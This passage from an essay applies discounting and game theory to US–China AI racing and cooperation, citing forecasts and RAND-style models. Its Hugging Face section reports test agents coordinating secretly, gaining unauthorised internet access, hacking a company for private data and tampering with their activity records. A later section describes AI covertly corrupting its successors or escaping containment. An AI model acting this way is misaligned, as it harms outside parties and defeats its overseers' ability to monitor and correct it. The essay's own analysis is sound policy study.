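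The dates then moved closer again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) brought forward the forecast for an "automated coder", defined as AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only small changes. By November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that all the forecasters thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. A company would rather have such a system and no human researchers than a team of the world's best researchers without AI.

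The main reason for the change in November was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR thought Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

Some people doubt the new dates. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. Naam is more sceptical, citing OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of real tasks that AI completes with 80 percent success grew much more slowly between June and October than the 2027 scenario implied. But METR's estimate is about Anthropic, and Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which has not released comparable detail, so the two findings could both be right.

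The table shows how much the forecasts depend on what people expect to arrive and when they made the forecast.

| Forecast made in | What would arrive | Expected date | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI that outperforms people at nearly all tasks | Even chance by 2047, in a survey of 2,778 experts | Rendall and colleagues |
| December 2025 | Superintelligence | Typical model date of July 2034 | 一色 |
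| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median of mid-2028 | AI Futures Project |
| September 2026 | AI that completes months-long AI research projects | Mid-2028, on some tentative extrapolations | Chan and colleagues |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | Lifland and colleagues |
| November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35 to 65 percent chance before 2028 | thezvi |

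Only the first, second and last rows describe something close to AGI or superintelligence as defined here. The other three are about coding or AI research, which AI could master well before it could replace people at most other cognitive work.

None of these forecasts gives a date for a catastrophe, but some researchers think one could come soon. thezvi's *AI #194* quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as seeing a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project worries that humanity might lose control of its future within three to twelve months.

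However, losing control and suffering the harm are different events. thezvi distinguishes the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, from a visible AI takeover and from everyone's death. Years could separate these events. Some people use "loss of control" to mean extinction, while others mean a gradual decline in human influence, so two forecasters who give the same date may be predicting very different losses.

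If disagreement about dates leaves a government very unsure when a catastrophe would come, it should discount the loss less than if it were sure of the average date. Suppose it thinks a catastrophe is equally likely to come in two years or in twenty. The average delay is eleven years, and at a discount rate of 7 percent a year, a loss eleven years away keeps 48 percent of its weight. But a loss in two years keeps 87 percent and a loss in twenty years keeps 26 percent, for an average of 57 percent. The average is higher because the possibility of an early catastrophe adds more weight than the possibility of a late one removes.

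### The break-in at Hugging Face

Some losses from AI have already happened. Chan and colleagues describe how OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 internal AI agents a set of cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet and, in July 2026, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done.

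The harm from the incident was a break-in and the exposure of private information. *Against racing to AGI* defines a catastrophe as 100 million deaths or something comparably bad, so the incident was not one by that definition. Chan and colleagues worry that more capable systems might keep operating outside their developers' computers and form networks that people would struggle to contain.

Even so, the incident weakens premise 2. The agents were internal systems undergoing tests, which shows that AI can harm outsiders before its developer has sold it. Rendall and colleagues cite the investigations of the incident as evidence that AI systems will knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, the signal that developers use to train them. A government can no longer treat that behaviour as purely hypothetical. It could still reasonably think that a break-in is a long way from a catastrophe, though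 one incident isn't enough to judge how far.

### When the prize and the catastrophe arrive together

Many arguments for racing compare the final prize with the risk of catastrophe. If both arrive with AGI, discounting the future reduces them by the same proportion. It makes AGI as a whole seem less important, but it cannot explain why a government would favour the prize. This is true even if nobody knows when AGI will arrive, as long as the prize and the catastrophe come at the same time.

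The interim gains would still come before any catastrophe. Suppose AGI is ten years away. Compared with restraint, racing brings a state an extra 0.8 a year until then. After that, it brings an expected share of the final prize worth 20 and an expected catastrophic loss of 30.

| | No discounting | 3 percent | 7 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim gains over ten years | 8.0 | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| Final prize | 20.0 | 14.9 | 10.2 |
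| Catastrophic loss | −30.0 | −22.3 | −15.3 |
| Net gain from racing | −2.0 | −0.6 | +0.5 |

The prize is worth two-thirds of the loss in every column, so racing would be a mistake at any discount rate if there were no interim gains. The interim gains are the smallest item in the table, but they are enough to make racing worthwhile at a discount rate of 7 percent, though not at 3 percent.

If AGI is only two years away, interim gains have little time to build up before the danger arrives. At a 7 percent discount rate, they are worth 1.4, the prize 17.5 and the loss 26.2, so racing leaves the state 7.3 worse off. The interim gains would have to be about six times as large each year to make racing worthwhile. The short forecasts from November therefore weaken the argument from timing for a government that believes them. The argument is much stronger for a government that expects AGI around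 2047, because it would have about two decades to collect interim gains.

The same reasoning applies to other kinds of short-termism. A leader who ignores everything after leaving office ignores both the prize and the catastrophe if AGI comes later, and counts only the interim gains. If AGI comes sooner, the leader counts both in full. Distrust of speculative forecasts should also affect how policymakers see both the prize and the danger. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would lead them to underestimate the danger but might also make them less likely to start a war over the prize. A government that believes in the prize but dismisses the danger as speculative is applying different standards of evidence to the two, and the timing gap can't explain that.

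A catastrophe could even come before the gains. If one country seemed close to a decisive advantage, its rival might attack to prevent it. At a 7 percent discount rate, a war two years before AGI would count for about 14 percent more, relative to the gains, than a war that coincided with AGI, so discounting would favour restraint. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either the United States or China would readily attack another nuclear power over a programme that looked harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think an attack would be more likely if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way.

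How large the timing gap is therefore depends on which catastrophe a government has in mind.

### Loss of control during development

If developers lose control of a system while building it, the harm would come with the final prize or before it. Chan and colleagues describe two ways this could happen as AI takes over more of the research. A system with harmful goals might secretly corrupt the development of its successors, or it might escape the computers meant to contain it. Either could happen before the developer had usable AGI. The state would also miss out on the prize, because a system outside its control would give it no lasting advantage.

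The harm could still take time to reach people. Astral Codex Ten puts the earliest date for misaligned AI to move against humans at 2030, after it has automated enough of the economy to survive without them. In a scenario with an intelligence explosion in 2027, the economy might boom for about three years before then, and governments might see little sign of trouble.

Discounting has little effect over such a short delay, but a leader's term of office can matter more. Donald Trump's term ends in January 2029. A president in his position who cared only about events in office would give no weight to an AI takeover in 2030, even if the decisive mistake came in 2027. An agreement would have to come before that mistake, because limits would no longer help once developers had lost control.

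### Gradual loss of human influence

AI could also weaken human control without any system disobeying its users. *Against racing to AGI* describes how competition might lead people to hand more and more decisions to AI systems, until human preferences had little effect on what companies and governments did. Each step could be voluntary and profitable. A company that let AI make its purchasing decisions might cut costs immediately, but the wider loss of human influence would appear only after many organisations had done the same.

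This case fits the argument from timing best. The gains come first, the catastrophe has no single date, and the full harm could come long after AGI. Suppose a loss of 30 falls evenly over the second decade after AGI, at 3 a year. Discounted to the arrival of AGI, the loss keeps about 63 percent of its weight at a discount rate of 3 percent and 36 percent at 7 percent. A slow loss might also be easier to overlook. Rendall and colleagues think the absence of nuclear war has made governments complacent, and they warn that success in getting early AGI to do what its designers want could do the same.

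The delay could be much shorter. In an intelligence explosion, changes that would otherwise take decades might take a few years. People might also lose the ability to reverse the process long before they suffered most of the harm, particularly if essential services depended on AI. A government that waited for clear evidence could therefore wait too long, even if it gave full weight to the later losses.

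### Misuse after the technology spreads

Misuse becomes more likely as more people gain access to dangerous capabilities. If open-weight models remain four to eight months behind the leading models, a capability that only the leading developers have today could be available to anyone within a year. The first serious attack might follow soon afterwards, but it might take much longer because attackers would still need materials, skill and the wish to cause mass death.

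A hazard rate can represent this uncertainty. Suppose that from the day a capability spreads, the yearly chance of catastrophe stays constant at h, and the discount rate is r. Averaged over all the dates on which the catastrophe might happen, the share of its weight that the loss keeps is approximately

h / (h + r)

At a discount rate of 7 percent and a hazard of 2 percent a year, the average wait for the catastrophe is about fifty years, and discounting reduces the loss to about 22 percent of its full value. If the hazard is 20 percent a year, the average wait falls to about five years and the loss is counted at 74 percent. A greater hazard therefore gives the loss more weight, both because the catastrophe is more likely within any given period and because it tends to come sooner.

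Assuming a constant hazard is a simplification. If the riskiest period comes immediately after a new capability appears, as Geist and Lohn believe, more of the danger would come early. Biology gives some support to this view. Chan and colleagues note that AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one patient at a time. Attackers could therefore have an advantage until defences caught up. In that case the losses might begin within months of the gains, and discounting would hardly reduce them.

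*Against racing to AGI* argues that some of the danger may also come later, because safeguards might prevent misuse for years and then fail when the technology, the institutions around it or the people with access change. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so the danger could last for decades after the country that built the first such system had lost its lead.

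## What a leading power has at stake after discounting

A catastrophe twenty years away can justify an agreement today if the catastrophe would be severe enough and the agreement would make it much less likely. A government deciding whether to cooperate has to weigh what it would give up in the meantime against the size of the later loss, how far off it is, and how much cooperation would reduce the risk.

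### The stake and the cost of restraint

The effective stake is

S = Δp × L / (1 + r)^t

Here Δp is how much cooperation lowers the probability of catastrophe, L is the loss to that state, r is its discount rate and t is the number of years until the catastrophe would happen. A purely self-interested government should cooperate if S is greater than K, the present value of the race gains it would give up. K includes lost interim gains and any reduction in the state's expected share of the final prize.

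S can be much smaller than the total danger even without discounting. L leaves out harm to other countries, so if two powers would each lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, each government counts only half the total. Δp depends on how well the agreement works. If an agreement would cut risk by ten percentage points when both sides comply and by none when one cheats, a government that expects cheating half the time should count only five points.

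Nobody has measured these quantities for AI, so these numbers are only an illustration. Suppose cooperation cuts the risk of a loss worth 1,000 by ten percentage points, which makes the stake 100 before discounting. Restraint costs 10 at the end of each year for five years. At a discount rate of 3.5 percent, that cost is worth 45 today, and cooperation is worthwhile if the catastrophe would come within about 23 years. At 15 percent, the cost is worth only 34, but cooperation is worthwhile only if the catastrophe would come within about 8 years, because the higher rate shrinks a distant loss much more than it shrinks the costs of the first five years.

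The table shows how the limit changes when one input changes.

| Change to the example | Limit at 3.5 percent | Limit at 7 percent | Limit at 15 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 23 years | 13 years | 8 years |
| Cooperation cuts the risk by 20 points | 43 years | 23 years | 13 years |
| Cooperation cuts the risk by 5 points | 3 years | 3 years | 3 years |
| Restraint costs 20 a year | 3 years | 3 years | 3 years |
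| Restraint lasts ten years | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| The loss is worth 10,000 | 90 years | 47 years | 24 years |

The discount rate hardly matters in the three rows with short limits. In each, the undiscounted stake equals the undiscounted cost, so cooperation is worthwhile only if the catastrophe would happen as early as the average payment. A lower discount rate helps when the stake is well above the cost and the only problem is the delay.

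The last row shows that an impatient government responds little to the size of the loss. A loss ten times larger extends the limit by 67 years at a discount rate of 3.5 percent but by only about 16 years at 15 percent.

If the date of the catastrophe is uncertain and the hazard rate is constant, cooperation in the original example is the better choice when the average wait for the catastrophe is less than about 35 years at a discount rate of 3.5 percent, or 13 years at 15 percent.

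The example has two simplifications that favour opposite conclusions. One is that restraint ends after five years. If it cost 10 a year forever, a patient government would give more weight to the later costs as well as to the later losses. At a discount rate of 3.5 percent, the costs would be worth 286 today, and that government would refuse restraint however soon the catastrophe was due. At 15 percent they would be worth 67, so an impatient government would accept restraint if the catastrophe was due within about three years.

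The other simplification is that L is 1,000 at every discount rate. This is reasonable for deaths, but not for lost income. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster ends a firm's future profits, so the loss is the discounted value of those profits. If a catastrophe ended an income of 35 a year that would otherwise have lasted forever, the loss on the day it happened would be 1,000 at 3.5 percent but 233 at 15 percent. The stake at 15 percent would then be at most 23, below the cost of 34, so the government would refuse even if the catastrophe were imminent.

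### Paying for safety alone

A state can pay for some safety measures by itself, such as research that it shares with its rival. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Olson calls a group privileged if at least one member would gain more from a collective good than the good's whole cost. Equivalently, that member's share of the group's total gain must be greater than the cost divided by the total gain.

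Suppose a research programme costs 40 today and would spare each of two states an expected loss of 100. Either state would pay for the programme alone, because its own gain exceeds the full cost. If the loss is ten years away and both states discount at 3.5 percent a year, the gain to each is worth 71 today, and either would still pay.

At 15 percent, each state gains only 25, so neither will pay for the programme alone. Together they gain 49, which is still more than the cost of 40, so both would benefit if each paid 20. Discounting has turned a privileged group into what Olson calls an intermediate group, in which no member will provide the good alone but the group is small enough for members to notice whether the others contribute. He concludes that such a group may or may not provide the good, and can't do so without some coordination. If the loss is more than about eleven and a half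 years away, even the combined gain is less than 40, and no way of dividing the bill would make the programme worthwhile to both states.

As the expected loss moves further into the future, a power can become unwilling to act alone well before joint action becomes pointless. At a 15 percent discount rate, either state would pay for the whole programme if the loss were less than about six and a half years away. If the loss were up to five years further away than that, they would need a deal.

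Even a privileged group may not provide the good. Olson says only that there is a "presumption" that it will, because its members may bargain over who pays and fail to agree. Two patient states, for example, might each refuse to start the programme in the hope that the other would.

If only one state is patient, it is likely to pay for everything. Suppose State 1 discounts at 3.5 percent and State 2 at 15 percent. State 1 would rather pay 40 than go without the programme, and State 2, knowing this, has little reason to contribute. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, predicted a similar imbalance in military alliances and other international organisations, where larger members pay more than their proportional share and the total is still too small. Their data came from NATO and the United Nations. Their reasoning was about size, but it should also apply to patience,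 because a patient state, like a large one, has a greater interest in the shared good.

Other countries would benefit from the programme without paying. The United States and China might still go ahead, since a few members of a large group may gain enough to pay for everyone. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out, the smaller group then faces its own collective action problem. The two powers could therefore fail to agree with each other even if they accepted that no other country would contribute.

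A state acting alone can provide research more easily than restraint. Abraham and colleagues assume in their RAND model that a catastrophe is just as likely with one racer as with two. Under that assumption, a state that holds back by itself is no safer and is less likely to win.

### The RAND model as a single choice

Abraham and colleagues assume that both states have the same information and view of the risks. As before, A is the payoff to the state that reaches AGI first, B is the payoff to the state that reaches it second, x is the chance that a state gets there first if it alone is cautious, and c is the loss both suffer if either races. State 1's expected payoffs are as follows.

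| | State 2 holds back | State 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 holds back** | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| **State 1 races** | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

If State 2 races, State 1 suffers c whatever it does, so c doesn't affect its choice. Racing then improves State 1's expected payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is positive when being first is worth more than being second. Neither state will hold back if it is sure the other will race, however large the catastrophe.

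If State 2 holds back, State 1 can avoid c by holding back too. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If c is larger than the reward on the left, it is a coordination game.

Abraham and colleagues define A as a present value, already discounted and adjusted for uncertainty. Adding a delay of t years before the loss, which their model leaves out, changes the condition for a prisoner's dilemma to

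(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c / (1 + r)^t

Suppose the reward for racing is 20, c is 25 and the loss comes two years after AGI. At a discount rate of 3.5 percent, c counts as 23.3, so the game is still a coordination game. At 15 percent it counts as 18.9, less than the reward, so the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The change happens at about 11.8 percent, which is above every official discount rate in the United States, Britain or China. With a delay this short, discounting would change the game only for a government that used a rate much higher than its own economists do.

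The patient government would still need to be very confident in its rival's restraint. The confidence it needs equals the reward for racing divided by the discounted loss, so the two-year delay raises the required confidence from 80 to 86 percent.

The reward also depends on how much speed a cautious state gives up. If A − B is 80, a reward of 20 means that x, the cautious state's chance of winning, is 0.25. If caution reduced that chance only to 0.4, the reward would be 8, and at a 15 percent discount rate the game would remain a coordination game for a delay of up to about eight years. Abraham and colleagues suggest this could happen if racing caused minor accidents and a public backlash that slowed the racer down. Cheaper or faster safety testing would have a similar effect.

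They also assume that one racer is as dangerous as two, though they acknowledge that the risk might be higher when both race. This assumption matters even more. Suppose a lone racer causes a loss of 25 and two racers cause a loss of 50, again two years after AGI. Holding back now then avoids a loss of 25, whatever the other state does. At a discount rate of 3.5 percent, avoiding that loss is worth 23.3, more than the reward of 20, so each state should hold back even if it expects the other to race, and they need no agreement. At 15 percent it is worth only 18.9, so each state should race even if it expects the other to hold back, which makes an agreement hard to keep.

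### When AGI could arrive in any round

In the repeated version of the RAND game, p is the probability that AGI does not arrive in a given round. In a round without AGI, each state receives an interim return of C if both are cautious, and a state that races alone receives F. As in the earlier example, each state fixes its pace at the start.

On average there are p / (1 − p) rounds of interim returns before AGI arrives. If p is 0.5 there is one, and if p is 0.9 there are nine. Mutual restraint is stable if

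c − (0.5 − x)(A − B) > (F − C) × p / (1 − p)

The left side is the benefit of restraint to a state once AGI arrives, which is the catastrophic loss it avoids minus the better chance of winning that racing would have brought. The right side is the income the state gives up before then by not racing.

Suppose c is 25, the reward is 20, and a lone racer earns an extra 2 per round. The left side is then 5, so restraint is stable only if the expected wait is less than 2.5 rounds, which requires p to be below about 0.71. A distant AGI therefore makes cooperation harder if F is greater than C.

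Abraham and colleagues list a high p among the conditions that make cooperation easier. But the effect of a distant AGI depends on whether caution or racing brings higher returns in the meantime. They are right if caution does, for example because customers prefer reliable systems.

| | Caution pays more before AGI (C > F) | Racing alone pays more before AGI (F > C) |
|---|---|---|
| **Loss is greater than the reward for racing** | Restraint is stable at any p | Restraint is stable only if AGI is near |
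| **Loss is smaller than the reward for racing** | Restraint is stable only if AGI is distant | Restraint is never stable |

There is little evidence that being ahead brings large commercial gains of its own, so F may not be much greater than C. But if military and intelligence advantages count, a government could easily think it would gain more by racing.

It might seem that an impatient government would care more about the interim gains, since they come first. In this model it doesn't. Let β be the discount factor from one round to the next, which Abraham and colleagues leave out. Let u be a state's expected payoff if AGI arrives in the current round and v its interim return if AGI does not. The value V of sticking to a given pace is

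V = (1 − p)u + p(v + βV)

Solving for V gives

V = [(1 − p)u + pv] / (1 − βp)

Restraint and racing have different values of u and v but the same denominator, which cancels when a state compares them. The condition for stable restraint is therefore the same at every discount rate, so a government that discounts at 15 percent a round reaches the same decision as one that doesn't discount at all.

Discounting reduces the interim gains and the AGI losses equally because AGI is equally likely to arrive in every round that the game reaches, which spreads both over the same dates in the same proportions. In the earlier example, by contrast, AGI was known to be ten years away, so all the interim gains came before the loss and a higher discount rate favoured racing.

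Discounting matters again in the repeated game if the catastrophe comes some time after AGI. With a two-year delay and a discount rate of 3.5 percent per year, the left side of the condition falls from 5 to 3.3, and restraint is stable only if p is below about 0.63. At 15 percent, the left side is negative, and restraint isn't stable at any p unless caution yields more in the meantime.

The discount rate also matters if racing makes AGI arrive sooner, which the RAND model rules out by keeping p the same at either pace. Suppose each round lasts a year and any catastrophe comes as soon as AGI arrives. Mutual restraint is worth 60 at that point and racing alone is worth 55. Until then, restraint returns 2 a year and racing alone returns 4. Suppose also that AGI has a 30 percent chance of arriving each year under restraint and a 50 percent chance if one state races. At a discount rate of 3.5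 percent, restraint is worth about 60 today and racing alone 57. At 15 percent, restraint is worth 50 and racing alone 52, so the state races to get the prize sooner, even though any catastrophe would arrive at the same time.

### Four strategic worlds

In the RAND model, no state will hold back against a rival that races. Roussel and colleagues find that a state sometimes should, because they assume instead that only the winner's approach to safety affects the risk of catastrophe. When one of two equally capable states pauses and the other races, the one that pauses still wins about 18 percent of the time under the model's main settings. A pause therefore makes the world somewhat safer even when the other state races.

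The model sets the value of a safe win at 1 and measures the harm from losing control of superintelligence against it. The outcome also depends on the capability gap between the states, the size of the winner's advantage and uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues call the four possible outcomes Preemption, Trust, Subversion and Safe Harmony.

The boundaries in the table come from their formulas for a winner-take-all race with little technical uncertainty. The second column of figures applies to a leader that would win 88 percent of the time if both states made the same choice.

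| World | What the states do | Harm, if they are level | Harm, if one is well ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Trust | Both pause if each trusts the other, and otherwise both race | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause without needing assurance | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

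The model does not include time, but its results change if states discount a harm that comes after the win. With no delay, two evenly matched states that think losing control would be ten times as bad as a safe win is good will both pause without needing assurance. If they discount at 15 percent a year, an expected delay of less than a year between the win and the harm is enough to move them into the Trust world, and a delay of about thirteen years moves them into Preemption. At 3.5 percent, the delays needed are about three and a half years and more than fifty years.

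When one state is well ahead, discounting affects the laggard first. If both states think losing control would be four times as bad as a safe win is good, both pause without discounting. At a 15 percent discount rate, the laggard starts racing once the delay before catastrophe exceeds about ten months, but the leader continues to pause until the delay is nearly eight years. The leader pauses for longer because racing adds little to its already high chance of winning, while the laggard has more to gain from taking risks.

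A smaller winner's advantage makes pausing easier. If the loser keeps 30 percent of the value of a safe win, the boundaries for evenly matched states fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. Greater uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible also lowers them. In both cases, discounting could shrink the harm further before the states began to race.

Roussel and colleagues base the 15 percent risk from racing on surveys of AI researchers, but they acknowledge considerable uncertainty, and the surveys asked about several kinds of bad outcome. They also treat the game as a single choice made by two unified states. They note that a party in power may make decisions against its country's long-term interests to win the next election, which is one way a state could act as if its discount rate were high.

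The paper argues that governments are starting to see loss of control as more harmful, which would move states away from Preemption. Its evidence is mainly opinion polls, expert statements and new safety institutes, mostly from 2023 and 2024. This evidence shows that concern spread, but not how much growth or military power any government would give up to reduce the danger. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay based on the same paper, accepts that investment and political rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect more benefit than harm from racing.

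### When both sides prefer to race

All of these games assume that the powers would be better off if both held back. This holds in the RAND model because someone builds AGI whatever the states choose, and mutual restraint only removes the danger. But if an agreement prevented AGI altogether, both powers would also give up the prize.

Suppose an agreement not to build AGI leaves each state with 0. If somebody builds it safely, the winner gets 100 and the loser gets −60. A catastrophe costs each state 1,000. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so a race that ends safely is worth 20 to each on average. If d is the probability of catastrophe, mutual racing is worth

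20 × (1 − d) − 1,000 × d

This is positive if d is below about 2 percent. Both states then prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, which game theorists call deadlock. Neither has reason to negotiate a pause, because it would not want one even if the other were certain to comply. If d is between 2 and 9 percent, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and above 9 percent it is a coordination game.

If the catastrophe comes ten years after the prize, discounting raises these boundaries.

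| Game | No discounting | 3.5 percent | 15 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | d below 2% | d below 3% | d below 7% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2% to 9% | 3% to 12% | 7% to 29% |
| Coordination game | d above 9% | d above 12% | d above 29% |

If the risk of catastrophe were 5 percent, two patient governments would be in a prisoner's dilemma and could benefit from a treaty with inspections and penalties. Two impatient governments, discounting at 15 percent a year, would be in deadlock, and better inspections would not make them want a treaty. If the risk were 15 percent, the patient governments would need only assurance that the other side would comply, while the impatient ones would also need a reason not to cheat.

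Deadlock occurs here because the benefit of winning is greater than the harm of losing. If the two were equal, a race that ended safely would be worth nothing on average, and both states would prefer a pause however small the risk of catastrophe. A government that greatly fears its rival's victory therefore has more reason to want a mutual pause than one that expects to do fairly well in second place. The boundary between a prisoner's dilemma and a coordination game doesn't depend on how bad losing is, because a state that races alone cannot lose in this example.

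### The objection that extinction is an unbounded loss

Some people would reject all these calculations for treating human extinction as a finite loss. If the loss is infinite, the effective stake is infinite whenever cooperation lowers the risk at all, regardless of the discount rate or delay.

Taken literally, this would justify absurd policies. A government that accepted this view would give up its whole economy to reduce the risk by one in a billion. It would also struggle to choose between two policies that each left some risk, because both would have an infinitely bad expected outcome. It would not always cooperate with its rival either, because it could use the same argument to justify racing if it thought the rival's AI was more likely to cause extinction than its own.

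Even an unlimited loss may fail to deter a race that has already begun. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds that the loss from a catastrophe shared by all players cancels out of the decision to deploy AGI, however large the loss and however patient the players. The same happens in the RAND model when a state expects its rival to race, since it will suffer the loss either way. Tan argues that his result applies because the rival's acceleration is now the default, which a state cannot hope to prevent. But the loss cancels only if holding back does nothing to reduce it. If two racers are more dangerous than one, or if a cautious state might still win, both the size of the loss and its date affect the decision.

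A finite value for life can still produce a very large stake. Jones values removing a 1 percent risk of death at $100,000 per person, which is about 116 percent of annual American output per person of about $86,000 (Stanford GSB, 2026).

Discounting takes a long time to make a stake that large unimportant. If removing that risk cost 1 percent of one year's GDP, paid today, the benefit would exceed the cost at a discount rate of 3.5 percent a year unless extinction was more than about 138 years away. Even at 15 percent, the limit would be 34 years. The objection is therefore nearly right in practice for a catastrophe expected within the next decade or two, provided that cooperation would remove a full percentage point of risk and the government accepts its own value for a life.

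It is wrong about the distant future. Counting the generations who would never be born might make the loss a thousand times larger, but at a 15 percent annual discount rate that would extend the limit by only about 49 years.

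## Why patience can help or harm cooperation between rivals

According to the argument from timing, a more patient government should be more willing to cooperate, because it gives more weight to a later catastrophe. But it also gives more weight to later gains from winning the race, so patience could lead it to cooperate more or compete harder.

### Restraint backed by later punishment

If two states play a prisoner's dilemma once, both race. If they play it every year, restraint can be stable, because a state that races this year can expect its rival to race next year. Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane were among the political scientists who developed this idea in the 1980s. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) summarises it as the claim that rivals can cooperate without any authority above them if the "shadow of the future" is long enough. This shadow is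 the influence that expected later dealings have on how rivals behave now. For example, two states might leave each other's spy satellites alone because each could shoot down the other's.

The table gives one state's payoff each year in an invented example.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 6 | 0 |
| **State races** | 10 | 3 |

Each state holds back until the other races, and then races forever itself. If one state cheats and its rival notices after a year, the cheater gains 4 in the first year and loses 3 in every later year. Even at a discount rate of 15 percent, the later losses are equivalent to losing 20 today. Cheating would be worthwhile only at a discount rate above 75 percent, so a state could be very impatient and still keep the agreement.

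Patience matters more when cheating stays hidden, because the cheat gains 4 every year until its rival notices. Cheating pays if it would go unnoticed for more than about sixteen years at a discount rate of 3.5 percent, eight years at 7 percent or four years at 15 percent. In Fearon's version of the game, a state will keep an agreement if

rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c) / (a − z)]

where Δ is the time its rival takes to detect cheating, z is the state's yearly benefit from the agreement, a is its yearly benefit from cheating and c is the yearly cost of having no agreement. The discount rate and the detection time appear only as a product, so halving the detection time does as much good as halving the discount rate. Better inspection could achieve the first, while nobody has a reliable way to make a government twice as patient.

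This assumes that the two states will keep dealing with each other. But an AI race may end when one side gains a decisive advantage, after which the loser can no longer punish the winner. Suppose the race has some chance of ending each year, and cheating doesn't affect who wins. With a one-year detection time, a state that discounts at 3.5 percent will cheat if that chance is above 41 percent, and a state that discounts at 15 percent will cheat if it is above 34 percent. Even a state that doesn't discount at all will cheat if it is above 43 percent, so perfect patience barely helps.

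The limits are lower if cheating also improves a state's odds of winning. If a year of secret racing raised its chance of winning a final prize worth 100 by five percentage points, the limits would fall to 22 percent and 14 percent, and even a perfectly patient state would cheat if the yearly chance of the race ending was above 25 percent. A known end date would be even worse for cooperation, because nobody could punish cheating in the last year and both states would race then. Restraint in the year before would then earn no reward, and by the same reasoning the agreement would fail in every earlier year. Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive therefore makes restraint easier to sustain.

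### Harder bargaining over the terms

States have to choose an agreement before they can enforce it, and they usually disagree about which one. Fearon models this as a war of attrition. Two agreements are possible, and both states would prefer either one to none, but each holds out for its favorite until one of them concedes. A patient state has more reason to hold out because it gives more weight to the years of better terms it could win. Delay also bothers it less, because it values an agreement next year almost as much as one today.

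Imagine that an agreement is worth 1 a year in total, that the two possible versions split this 60–40 and 40–60, and that each state loses 0.5 a year while there is no agreement. If neither concedes at once, the average wait in Fearon's model is

0.2 / (1.8 × r)

where 0.2 is the difference between the better and worse terms. That is a little over three years at a discount rate of 3.5 percent and about nine months at 15 percent. Patience makes the agreement easier to keep but slower to reach.

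A three-year wait could be too long for AI. The forecasters who in November expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would expect the most important decisions to have been made by then. But governments that shared this view would also lose more from delay, so they would settle sooner. If each lost 2 a year without an agreement, the patient states would settle in about fourteen months on average. An agreement that both sides expected to last only a few years would also give them less to fight over.

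The size of the effect depends on how easily states can compromise. Fearon allows only two versions of the agreement, although he acknowledges that real negotiators can usually divide an issue in many more ways. He suggests that new offers may be hard to make because a government first has to win over its own agencies and interest groups. This difficulty seems likely to arise with an AI agreement, which would affect companies, armed forces and intelligence services.

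### Advantages that keep paying

In 2000 the economists Michelle Garfinkel and Stergios Skaperdas gave another reason why patience might harm cooperation. If winning today makes a state stronger tomorrow, the rewards of victory build up over time, and a state that cares more about the future gives the later rewards more weight.

Two rivals might share 100 a year equally, with each spending 20 a year to guard its half and keeping 30. The winner of a decisive contest would take the whole 100 a year and no longer need a guard. With even odds, each side could expect 50 a year from fighting, which is 20 more than from peace, but the contest would cost each side 200 today. The extra 20 a year is worth 571 today at a discount rate of 3.5 percent, so a patient state fights, but only 133 at 15 percent, so an impatient state keeps the peace. Both would do better if they could agree to stop guarding,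 but each would fear that the other might secretly rearm.

A risk of catastrophe weakens this argument but does not necessarily defeat it. A state that discounts at 3.5 percent would still prefer to fight if the chance of the contest destroying both states' income forever was below 26 percent. For a state that discounts at 7 percent, the limit is 12 percent. The more patient state accepts more danger because the immediate cost of the contest matters less to it. These limits count only lost income and would fall if the states also cared about the people a catastrophe would kill.

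In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley tested a related problem with 72 students in 2009. One player repeatedly offered the other a share of a resource. If the second player refused, both paid a cost and a lottery gave the whole resource to one of them for the rest of the game. The first player's chance of winning the lottery rose from 30 percent in the first round to 70 percent afterwards. The second player could therefore expect worse offers later, and the first player had no way to promise otherwise.

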